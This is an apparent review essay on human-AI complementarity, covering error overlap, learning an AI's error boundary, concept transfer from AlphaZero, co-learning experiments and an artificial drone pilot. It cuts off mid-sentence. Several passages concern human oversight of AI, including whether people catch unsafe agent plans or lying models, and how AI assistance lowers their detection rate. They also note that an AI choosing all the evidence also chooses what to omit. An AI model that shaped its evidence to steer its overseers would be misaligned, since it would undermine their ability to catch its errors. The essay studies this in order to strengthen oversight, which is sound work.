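Complementarity is the case in which a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. How much better they could do depends on how often one is right when the other is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this with 3,957 questions, many of a kind that comes up in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. Three people recruited online answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human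 one. These are the results for people and Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, working separately:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

If every question went to whichever partner had the right answer, the pair would fail only on the 22 percent that both got wrong. Its accuracy would be 78 percent, or 12.7 points better than Sonnet alone. In general,

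largest possible gain over the better partner = share of cases that only the weaker partner gets right

This gain depends heavily on how far the errors overlap. The next table keeps both partners' accuracies the same and changes only the overlap.

| Overlap in errors | Both wrong | Best possible accuracy | Gain over Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 34.7 points |
| As much as chance would produce | 13.0% | 87.0% | 21.7 points |
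| As observed | 22.0% | 78.0% | 12.7 points |
| People miss everything Sonnet misses | 34.7% | 65.3% | 0 points |

In the last row, people are still right 62.5 percent of the time, but Sonnet gains nothing from working with them.

People complemented Sonnet better than a second AI did. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. This is a good reason to keep people involved even when they are no more accurate than another model.

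Reaching 78 percent would require perfect knowledge of whom to believe. On 28.2 percent of the questions, one partner was right and the other wrong. If someone picks the right partner on a fraction *q* of those questions, then

accuracy = 49.8% + 28.2% × *q*

Choosing by coin toss gives 63.9 percent, which is worse than always using Sonnet. The chooser has to be right on more than 55 percent of these questions to beat Sonnet. Being right on 70 percent would bring the pair to about 69.5 percent.

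Shi and colleagues tried to automate the choice, for example by taking whichever answer came with more confidence. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, partners and ways of measuring confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better partner. Confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones reliably enough. A right answer from Sonnet came with more confidence than a wrong one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For agreement among the human raters, the figure was 64 percent.

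*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in forecasting. Current models' errors were not related to human errors in a way that would guarantee a gain from combining human and model forecasts, and prompts designed to make the models err differently had little effect.

### Learning where an AI fails

People might choose better than these rules if they knew where the AI tends to fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. The researchers used an assembly-line game to study how people learn this boundary. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and participants could either accept its verdict or press a button that always gave the correct answer. Accepting paid 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was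 wrong, while the button paid nothing. Accepting therefore made sense only when Marvin was more than 80 percent likely to be right. Participants could not learn which objects were defective, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

In one game, an AI called Marvin failed on small circles. The player first stopped trusting it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that the colour didn't matter. To use Marvin well, the player had to form a concept that covered its failures.

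People scored higher when one description, such as "red squares", covered all of Marvin's failures than when it took two. They generally did worse when the objects had more features. If Marvin failed on most but not all of the objects in its weak category, people still improved with practice. But if it also failed on 15 percent of the other objects, only about half of them made the right choice and practice barely helped. They may have had little reason to learn in that version, because accepting Marvin's verdict outside its weak category earned only 1 cent on average instead of 4. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of participants as likely spam, which may have excluded some who tried but failed to learn.

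Real AI systems rarely fail on a category as simple as small circles. Bansal and colleagues point out that errors can seem random to a person who doesn't see the features that cause them. If a drone's camera misjudges wet ground, the pilot can learn to distrust it after rain, but if it misjudges a texture for which the pilot has no concept, its mistakes will seem random. Shared concepts would help even if the partners never discussed a particular case, because the pilot could then describe where the camera fails.

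### What happened when researchers combined people and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

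The average hides a large difference. Combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger than the AI, but fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. One group of researchers used the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
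| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but part of the explanation may simply be that the person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of these systems. A person who was better than the AI could match the better of the two just by ignoring it, while a weaker person had to give up their own opinion most of the time to do the same.

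Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better partner working alone. The second figure rests on only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Still, making AI more capable has evidently not been enough to close this gap.

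The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers treat this as exploratory because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. It makes sense, though, because partners who do different parts don't have to decide whose answer to use on every case. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) describes a study in which chemists working alone identified compounds with certain properties about 66 percent of the time and a machine did so about 72 percent. When the chemists' intuition guided which data the machine gathered, accuracy rose to about 76 percent.

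### What should match and what should stay independent

Partners could share a vocabulary for the task, an understanding of the limits of each other's competence, and their judgments on particular cases. Research on teams often groups these together, but the evidence suggests treating them differently.

People and AI should form their initial judgments independently. Shi and colleagues also had people answer their questions with AI help. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. Human accuracy hardly changed overall, from 62.5 to 61.7 percent, but it fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on the questions Sonnet got wrong when working alone. That would lower the pair's best possible accuracy from 78 percent to about 72. In another version, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. This raised human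 accuracy to 64.5 percent overall, which would look like a success if reported alone, but lowered it from 36.2 to 21.8 percent on the questions Gemini got wrong.

The loss could matter a good deal for safety. People recognised 89.7 percent of detailed unsafe plans when working alone, 81.2 percent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 percent with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the difference. They suggest that people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. They also cite a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the AI's verdict.

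The 78 percent ceiling applies only to choosing between two finished answers. Partners can also talk after each has formed a judgment, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that a person and an AI system who exchange information may settle on an answer that neither proposed at first.

By contrast, partners should share the same, accurate view of the boundaries of each other's competence. The pilot and the drone must agree on which of them judges wet ground better. If both wrongly rate the drone as better, they will agree but still choose badly. The experiment with Marvin shows that people can learn such boundaries when they are simple, and the failures of automatic choice show how much is lost when nobody knows them.

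Vocabulary is a harder case, because partners who group things the same way may also make the same mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, imagine two radiologists who are each right 75 percent of the time. If they trained at the same institution and learned the same rules of thumb, the correlation between their errors might be 0.8. Both would then be wrong on about 21 percent of cases, so even always picking the correct radiologist when they disagree would raise accuracy by less than 4 percentage points. If they had different expertise and a correlation of 0.4, both would be wrong on about 14 percent of cases, and accuracy could rise by about 11 points.

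Partners can share a concept without sharing all of its errors if they agree on what follows from it but recognise instances of it in different ways. For both the pilot and the drone, "safe landing site" should mean ground that will hold the drone's weight and let it take off again. But the pilot might recognise such a site by the colour of the grass, and the drone by radar. If both relied on whether the ground looked flat in a photograph, they might both mistake a flooded field for a safe site.

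Support for matching vocabulary comes more from reasoning than from experiments. Shi and colleagues varied the help people received and the method of choosing between answers, but not how well people and models understood each other's terms. Researchers could test this directly by giving some pairs a common set of terms for describing cases, keeping the partners' judgments separate, and measuring whether those pairs got better at predicting which partner was right.

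### Whether "teammate" is the right word

Some researchers think that calling AI a teammate makes its limits harder to see. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word encourages designers to imitate human abilities rather than use the distinctive abilities of computers, and that it may mislead and disappoint users. He prefers terms like "supertool", which make clear that a person is in control and responsible. Sarkar, another critic whom McCarthy quotes, points out that nobody talks about a carpenter collaborating with a hammer.

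The objection is most persuasive when applied to competence. A human colleague who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easier one of the same kind, so we can infer a lot from a few successes. An AI system may not follow that pattern, and someone who thinks of it as a colleague may trust it with problems it can't solve.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee advising on military uses of AI, says that members of a team depend on one another's work but need not have equal abilities, responsibility or authority. After a building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers worked with search dogs and drones, and the dogs did not need to search the way a person would. The committee also notes general agreement that a human should be in charge.

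Joint activity theory offers a reply that doesn't depend on calling AI a "tool" or a "teammate". McCarthy describes researchers in this tradition who reject both labels and instead measure how well the whole arrangement performs and ask whether its parts can coordinate. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) uses this tradition's list of eight qualities of a good partner, such as showing what it is doing, accepting direction and knowing its own limits. A system could have all eight without resembling a person. The two sides are closer than they sound, since the National Academies committee cites earlier work by Klein, Feltovich and Woods as making points similar to Shneiderman's.

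This reply shows that people and AI systems can depend on each other in ways that carpenters and hammers don't, but not that the word "teammate" is harmless. Still, McCarthy cites evidence that people attribute minds and intentions to machines with very little prompting, so changing the word may not help much. Correcting specific false expectations, such as the belief that a drone that lands well on gravel will also land well on mud, would probably be more useful. The word also gives researchers little information. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 papers on "human-AI teams" into five quite different types. In one study, a person and an AI checked faces at the entrance to a building, while in another, two people and an AI took reconnaissance photographs from the air.

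### When the AI is better at most of the task

It becomes much harder for a person to add to the AI's accuracy as the AI improves. Suppose an AI is right 95 percent of the time, a person is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The person alone is right in 3.5 percent of cases, and the AI alone is right in 28.5 percent. Someone who picks the right partner in 80 percent of these cases, which would be an excellent record with Sonnet, would lower the pair's accuracy to 92.1 percent, below the AI's own 95 percent. They would have to pick correctly 89 percent of the time just to match the AI.

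A person who reviews everything is therefore likely to make the results worse, but one who reviews a few well-chosen cases may improve them. Suppose that in every 100 cases, the AI marks 10 as uncertain and gets 6 of them right, and it gets 89 of the other 90 right. If the person takes over the 10 uncertain cases and gets 8 right, accuracy rises from 95 to 97 percent. The person never sees the AI's mistake in the other 90 because the AI was confident about it.

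*Human-AI Complementarity* found this pattern in actual fact-checking, where the AI was more accurate than people overall. When people judged every item, AI help made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI. The combination was more accurate than either alone only when the AI judged the items it was confident about and people judged the rest. On those remaining items, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, significantly less often than people. Giving people AI help on them raised accuracy further. Dividing the items this way worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, which was much less true in the wider range of tasks that Shi and colleagues tested.

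People and AI may also be able to use each other's strengths only temporarily. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that complementarity is possible only if an AI becomes good enough to help a person before it becomes good enough to replace them. The more their information overlaps, the smaller the gap between these two levels of ability, partly because people treat the AI's advice as new evidence even when it repeats what they already know.

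As the AI gets stronger, the person's second opinion on each case matters less, but information that only the person has becomes more valuable. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows whether a patient takes their medication, which may not be in the electronic record. That knowledge could improve the decision even if the AI is much better at interpreting test results, but only if the doctor can express it in terms the AI can use. A shared vocabulary for facts and goals therefore matters at least as much with a stronger AI.

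Someone still has to notice if the stronger partner makes a mistake. Shi and colleagues suggest that AI systems could produce evidence, tests or small steps that people can check even if they couldn't have found the answer themselves. An AI that chooses all the evidence also chooses what to leave out, so people should be able to ask for their own tests. For example, a pilot who can't interpret the drone's radar could have the drone drop a weight on the landing site to see whether the weight sinks.

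## Training people and AI systems together

If a drone's concept of a safe landing site differs from the pilot's, the middle of a rescue is too late to find out. In training, the mismatch does little harm, and an instructor can pick cases likely to expose it. Lynn and colleagues model concept sharing on this kind of teaching. Suppose a student pilot picks a ploughed field for an emergency landing because it is flat. The instructor agrees that it is flat but asks which way the furrows run, since landing across them could flip the aircraft. The student's concept of a landable field now includes the direction of the furrows, and the instructor can check this by asking about another field.

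People can learn an AI system's concepts, the system can learn theirs, or both can adapt. The best choice probably depends on who has the better concept for the job. People can learn from a chess program that beats every human player, but only the person who will use a tool can say what counts as convenient. If each can detect something the other can't, both may have to adapt.

### Grandmasters learn from a chess program

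AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another to help with a task, and they represented each one as a vector in the network. Their method had five steps:

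1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and some lines that it rejected.
2. They recorded the network's activity *z* after each move and looked for a vector *v* for which *v* · *z* was higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. Among the vectors that met this condition, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size. If the lines differed mainly in one number, for example, the vector could pick out that number and ignore the rest.
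3. They searched for other positions in which the same vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one. These served as examples of the concept.
4. They checked whether the concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the examples. They trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.
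5. They checked whether the concept was new by trying to rebuild its vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1 percent.

They then taught 13 of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster got a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. After trying the puzzles, the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's best lines for them, without any names or explanations. Finally, they tried new puzzles that used the same concepts.

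| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 percent correct. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move exposed Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and still gain an advantage. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

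The result is encouraging but weak. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and note that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two, so the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figures.

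The study also didn't test grandmasters on what they could learn from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The researchers did run this comparison on the artificial student, which learned something from random positions, though much less than from the selected ones. Some of the grandmasters' improvement may therefore have come from learning to look harder for strange moves whenever a puzzle comes from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues think such experienced players were less prone to this than weaker ones would be. Since a correct answer meant AlphaZero's move, the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is a good standard in chess only because AlphaZero plays so well.

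The grandmasters seem to have learned to recognise something nobody could name. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what their two example puzzles for one concept have in common. So a grandmaster who disagreed with AlphaZero about a new position would have had no way to discuss it.

### An AI system learns a person's categories

In machine learning, a person usually labels examples and a program learns to reproduce the labels. But people often haven't fully defined the category they are teaching. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) describes Mocha, a tool built on the idea that people work out their definitions while they label. Mocha takes an item the user has labelled, generates a very similar one that it predicts will get a different label, and asks the user about it.

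Suppose a manager is teaching a program to spot rude messages and has labelled "Send it now" as rude. Mocha might then have the manager label "Send it now, please" and "Send it now or we'll miss the flight". The program learns from these labels where the boundary lies, and choosing them may also make the manager realise that urgency excuses bluntness. The paper says a laboratory study with eighteen people confirmed that Mocha was effective and usable.

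Another method is active learning, in which the program presents the teacher with the cases it finds most ambiguous. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, says that this makes learning faster and more accurate. But the program won't present a case that it classifies wrongly with full confidence, so the teacher should choose some cases too.

*Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025) compared a program that adopted a person's labels with one that weighed them. Each of 69 people worked with a program to sort ten pictures of notched circles into three categories. The people saw each circle in grey, so they could judge its lightness, its size and the direction of its notch, but not its colour. The program received only the lightness and colour. Neither could sort the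 circles accurately alone. They took turns proposing a label (A, B or C) for each circle, for a total of 200 turns.

People could always accept or reject the program's proposals. The program followed one of three rules for theirs: always accept, always reject, or accept with a probability that depended on its own categories:

chance of accepting = fit of the proposed label ÷ fit of the current label (or 1, if that is smaller)

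The fit of a label is how likely the program's own category for the circle would be if that label were right. Suppose that probability is 60 percent under label B and 30 percent under label A. If the program currently uses B and the person proposes A, it accepts half the time, but if it uses A and the person proposes B, it always accepts.

Okumura and colleagues scored the final labels by how closely they matched what the two partners' observations would support if combined. A perfect match scores 1.

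| Program's rule | Program's labels | Person's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always reject | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Always accept | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Weigh the proposal | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The program did far better when it took the person's proposals into account. Weighing the proposals was not significantly better than accepting all of them, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer mutual adaptation to plain teaching on a task like this. Weighing them might help more when the teacher is unreliable, because it partly protects the program from bad labels, but the experiment didn't test that.

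The program's private categories ended up about equally accurate under all three rules. The shared labels contained information from both partners, but the categories behind them had hardly changed. The program never saw a notch, so it could hardly have formed a category based on notches. Partners with different senses may often end up with a name they can both use well but different ways of recognising what it refers to.

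### When both partners adapt

In co-learning, people and AI systems that work together adapt to each other and learn together over time. Van den Bosch, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Six Challenges for Human-AI Co-learning* that machines in mixed teams should have models of the task, their own role and the roles of others, and should be able to explain and clarify their states to their partners.

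An older technique, cross-training, shows how this could work in practice. Members of human teams cross-train by temporarily doing one another's jobs. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, adapted the technique to a simple job in which a person places three screws and a robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws first, and others want each one drilled before they place the next. The pair practised in a simulator by alternating between two phases:

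1. In their normal roles, the person placed screws and the robot drilled. The robot counted what the person did in each situation, which gave it probabilities for what the person would do next.
2. With the roles reversed, the person drilled and the robot placed screws as it had seen the person do. Whenever the person drilled in a given situation, the robot added a fixed amount to the value it assigned to drilling there.

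The robot then computed a new plan from the updated probabilities and values. Nikolaidis and Shah compared this with a standard method in which the person kept placing screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. The study had 36 participants, and the robot always started with a plan that clearly differed from what the person wanted.

After cross-training, 96 percent of the drilling actions that people expected matched the robot's plan, compared with 75 percent after training by ratings. People then did the job with a real robot. Among the 20 who liked to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one, those who had cross-trained moved at the same time as the robot for 5.4 seconds rather than 3.2. They spent 7.2 seconds waiting for it rather than 10.2, a decrease of 29 percent, not the 41 percent given in the paper. They also said they trusted the robot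 more.

It isn't clear how much of this came from swapping roles. A person who drills the screws shows the robot exactly what to do, while a person who rates the robot only tells it whether one action was acceptable. In a fairer comparison, both groups would demonstrate the drilling, but the robot would take over the person's job in only one group. That would show whether people learn anything from watching the robot do their work.

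Later work has continued this approach without settling the question. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015) again found advantages over standard methods, and suggested using the robot's uncertainty about a person's next action to detect human errors. *SymBridge* (2025) reports that people got better at interacting with a virtual robot over several rounds, and that the robot's actions improved after the researchers retrained its model on their feedback. However, a different group used the retrained model, so the study doesn't show two partners adapting to each other. Studies in this area can also be small. One included in the review *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) had 16 participants.

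*Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025) tested co-learning with 45 people who each worked with a simulated robot to rescue earthquake victims. The researchers gave each partner knowledge that the other lacked. For example, the robot had information that standing in a doorway protected them from aftershocks, and the person knew that mud slowed them down. In one group, the partners could learn only from each other's behaviour. In the other, they could also explain things or give instructions, and headquarters sometimes asked the person to think about why the robot was doing something.

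Two groups of people watched a robot go to a doorway and stand still before each aftershock. One group also got explanations, and everyone in it could later say where the robot would be when an aftershock was coming. In the other group, 12 of 22 could, and many people put the behaviour in the wrong category, thinking the robot was doing nothing.

People often made up reasons for what they saw. One participant who watched the robot walk through mud concluded that robots were allowed to and humans weren't. The breakdowns described by Klein and colleagues stay hidden in this way, because people explain away each oddity. At the end, 14 of 44 people still expected the robot to walk through mud. Some of them may have been right, because the robot learned to avoid mud only if someone taught it.

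Better understanding did little to improve performance. The group with explanations was caught in the open by fewer aftershocks (an average of 8.5, compared with 11.1), but no other performance measure differed significantly. That group also found the task more mentally demanding. Van den Bosch and colleagues think longer training might turn the extra effort into better results, which is plausible but untested. The researchers had also scripted what the robot would learn and when, so the study is really about how people learn from a robot that explains itself.

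### A training session for one new term

Lynn and colleagues suggest that a person and ECCO could build up concepts over a series of conversations, and that this could be a form of co-training if the person were learning the terms too. *A Preliminary Expansion of the Natural Conversation Framework* (Bruni, 2025) lists the kinds of exchange such conversations would need. An existing framework for chatbots had a pattern in which the AI teaches a person and one in which it quizzes them. Bruni's expansion, which is still only a design, adds the reverse of each, so that an image analyst could teach an AI to tell two types of tank apart and then quiz it.

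The following session uses made-up numbers. A pilot wants to teach drone 2's software the word "linking", which means that drone 2 is in position to pass radio signals between drones 1 and 3. The radios have a range of two miles. As before, a bend of 0° means that the three drones are in a straight line.

| Case | Miles to drones 1 and 3 | Bend | Pilot's label | "Bend under 30°" | "Within 2 miles of both" |
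|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0° | Linking | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1.5 and 1.2 | 10° | Linking | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3.0 and 2.5 | 80° | Not linking | No | No |
| 4 | 2.6 and 1.0 | 60° | Not linking | No | No |
| 5 | 1.4 and 1.6 | 70° | Linking | No | Yes |
| 6 | 1.3 and 1.1, with a ridge in the way | 5° | Linking | Yes | Yes |

The pilot starts with cases 1 to 4. Both rules in the table fit all four, just as a single ring of drones fitted several meanings of "surround". The software picks the rule about the bend because that rule resembles "between", a concept the software already has.

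To choose between the rules, the partners need a case where the rules give different answers. Case 5 is borderline because drone 2 is well off to one side, more "beside" the other two than "between" them. The software labels drone 2 as not linking, while the pilot labels it as linking.

The software would learn more by asking the pilot for the reason behind case 5 than by storing it as an exception. The pilot explains that the drone only has to pick up both signals, so the software switches to the rule about distance.

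In case 6, drone 2 counts as linking under both rules and in the pilot's judgment, but its receiver picks up nothing from drone 3 because a ridge blocks the signal. The pilot hadn't thought about ridges. Both partners now use "linking" to mean that usable signals arrive from both drones, and the software uses distance and terrain to predict where that will happen. If they had relied only on the pilot's judgment, they would have agreed on a concept that failed in the mountains.

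In a test on unseen cases, the pilot and the software label each case separately, so that neither can copy the other, and then compare their answers with the signals that actually arrive. Some cases should change the conditions, for example by using a radio that reaches four miles or adding a fourth drone to the chain. Both should also say what follows from each label, such as whether drone 2 has to move if drone 3 drops back half a mile.

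About half the test cases should be examples of linking. If nine out of ten were, two partners who each said "linking" at random 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of the cases. With an even split, partners who said it at random half the time would agree on only half. A small test can also miss disagreement. If the partners would disagree on one case in ten, a test with 20 randomly chosen cases would show no disagreement 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). Cases near the boundary are likely to reveal more than random ones, so there is good reason to keep some of them out of the training and use them in the test.

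### What can go wrong

People may take over the machine's categories without noticing. In the experiment with the circles, Okumura and colleagues estimated that people accepted about 85 percent of the program's proposals when the proposed label fitted their own categories at least as well as their current one. They also accepted about 20 percent of the proposals that didn't fit at all. That is a modest effect, and the instructions had told people to cooperate. The effect could be stronger with a fluent assistant that someone consults all day, and Okumura and colleagues cite evidence that language models already influence how people speak and write.

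The grandmasters trained in order to adopt a machine's category, but doing so is harmful when the category leaves out something the person used to notice. Suppose the pilot used to avoid linking positions close to power lines, but the software rates positions only by signal. After a month of training, the pilot may do the same. One safeguard is to have people sort the same set of cases before and after training. If an answer has moved towards the machine's, someone should check which answer was right.

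Errors can also spread from the person to the machine. Bruni assumes that users answer the AI's questions about concepts correctly, and a program that accepts every label depends on the same assumption. The pilot's answer to case 6 shows how easily this assumption can fail.

Agreement may also hold only for the situations the partners practised. Nikolaidis and Shah tested people on the same three screws they had trained with, and Okumura and colleagues used the same ten circles throughout. Van den Bosch and colleagues changed the maps but kept the same four kinds of problem. The grandmasters faced unseen puzzles, but these came from the same 13 concepts. Nikolaidis and Shah also point out that a robot tuned to one worker's habits may be a poor partner for another, so agreement may not carry over to a new colleague either.

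Even when training succeeds, a later update to the model may undo it. There is little direct evidence about how often this happens, because the experiments with grandmasters, screws, circles and rescue robots all ended before anyone updated the system and retested the same people. But Schut and colleagues found their chess positions by looking for ones where two versions of AlphaZero only 75 rating points apart chose different moves. More training can evidently change a system's decisions in particular cases while making it only a little better overall.

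An update that makes the AI more accurate can make the team less accurate. Suppose a drone's software judges 80 of 100 landing sites correctly, and training has taught the pilot to recognise the other 20 and check them. If the pilot's checks are always right, the pair gets all 100 right. An update then raises the software's score to 90, but 8 of its 10 errors are on sites it used to get right. The pilot keeps checking the same 20 sites, catching two errors and missing eight, so the pair now gets 92 right. If the team had saved its test cases from training, it could run them again after the update, and the pilot could practise on the ones where the software's answer had changed.

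## Keeping understanding shared while the work changes

A team can also lose its agreement when the work changes, even without a software update. Suppose that at nine o'clock a pilot tells a drone to stay clear of the north road, where a rescue helicopter is landing. The helicopter leaves at ten, and a second pilot takes over at eleven. The drone still has the instruction, so it flies the long way round. The new pilot notices the detour, assumes there is a hazard on the road, and sends an ambulance the long way too.

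Everyone understood the instruction at nine. Its purpose ended at ten, and the first pilot left at eleven without passing on the reason for it, but the instruction stayed in the drone's memory. The meaning of its words can also change. If workers put up a crane where the helicopter had been, "clear" would depend on height as well as distance, much as "near" depends on the sensor.

People often prevent such mistakes by volunteering information. Anyone who saw the helicopter leave could have mentioned it. A series of experiments with an artificial pilot shows what can happen when a team member rarely does this.

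### An artificial pilot joins the crew

These experiments are dated because their artificial pilot predates today's language models. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a task in which three partners fly a simulated drone and photograph targets in 40-minute missions. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target. The pilot agrees a speed and altitude with the photographer, who then tells the others whether the picture is good. They communicate only by text chat. The researchers inserted "roadblocks", such as a new target mid-mission, to see whether teams could adapt.

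The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the artificial pilot on a model of human cognition, with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It still had trouble with ordinary English, so the researchers gave its human partners templates for their messages.

Thirty teams flew five missions each. In ten teams the artificial pilot flew the drone, and in another ten the pilot was a person as new to the task as the other two members. In the last ten, the pilot was a trained researcher who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments.

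| | Artificial pilot | Inexperienced person | Trained researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Average number of status updates | 15 | 19 | 26 |

The difference in team score between the first two columns was not statistically significant. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, the journal report of the experiment, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) conclude that teams with the artificial pilot did as well as the inexperienced human teams over a whole mission but handled individual targets less efficiently. Only the teams with the trained researcher improved significantly with practice.

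The artificial pilot seems to have had more trouble working with people than flying. It averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple software partners, better than the inexperienced human pilots, but only 608 with human partners. Technical faults may explain some of the drop, since it stopped responding in four missions.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, trace the problem to the artificial pilot's poor anticipation. It knew what information it needed, but didn't know in time what its partners needed. Its passivity also seems to have spread to them. In teams with an inexperienced human pilot, questions about other members' status fell from about 14 in the first mission to 7 in the last, which suggests that people were learning what to send before anyone asked. In teams with the artificial pilot, such questions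 stayed between 5 and 6.

The artificial pilot's teams seem to have both requested and offered less information, and they don't seem to have learned to anticipate one another. The researchers describe these teams as asking for information more than they offered it, but that doesn't fit the researchers' own counts well, because the teams gave about 15 status updates and asked fewer than 6 questions about status.

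Teams that offered more information unasked tended to perform better and handle roadblocks better. This is a correlation, and a team that is doing well may have more time to send updates. The teams with the trained researcher as pilot are better evidence, because the experimenters decided which teams got that pilot. But the researcher was also an expert at the task and asked well-timed questions, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from offering information.

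People's beliefs about the pilot may have mattered too. In an earlier experiment with 20 teams, every pilot was human, but the researchers told the other two members of half the teams that their pilot was artificial. Those members liked the pilot more and felt less burdened by the last mission. According to Demir and colleagues, their teams also planned less and handled targets less efficiently, although Cooke and colleagues found no difference in overall team scores. When asked afterwards, 90 percent of the people told their pilot was artificial said they had at some point suspected it was human. The question was leading, but their answers leave some doubt about what they had believed during the missions.

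In a third experiment, a researcher imitated the artificial pilot for ten missions with each of 20 teams. The teams gradually offered more information and asked for less. They got better at coping with broken displays, but worse at coping when the pilot misunderstood or failed to anticipate something. The later misunderstandings may have been harder, but the result suggests practice with a machine doesn't automatically make people better at repairing its misunderstandings.

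A current language model wouldn't need message templates, but these experiments can't show whether it would tell the photographer about a change of altitude before being asked. The review *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* still attributes poor coordination in mixed teams to machines that don't anticipate what their partners need, though it relies on research with remotely piloted aircraft.

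### When the goal file is out of date

People now often leave AI agents written goals and instructions to work from, sometimes for weeks. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a paper from Microsoft Research, examined three teams that worked with agents to different degrees. They describe how shared understanding changes as a cycle:

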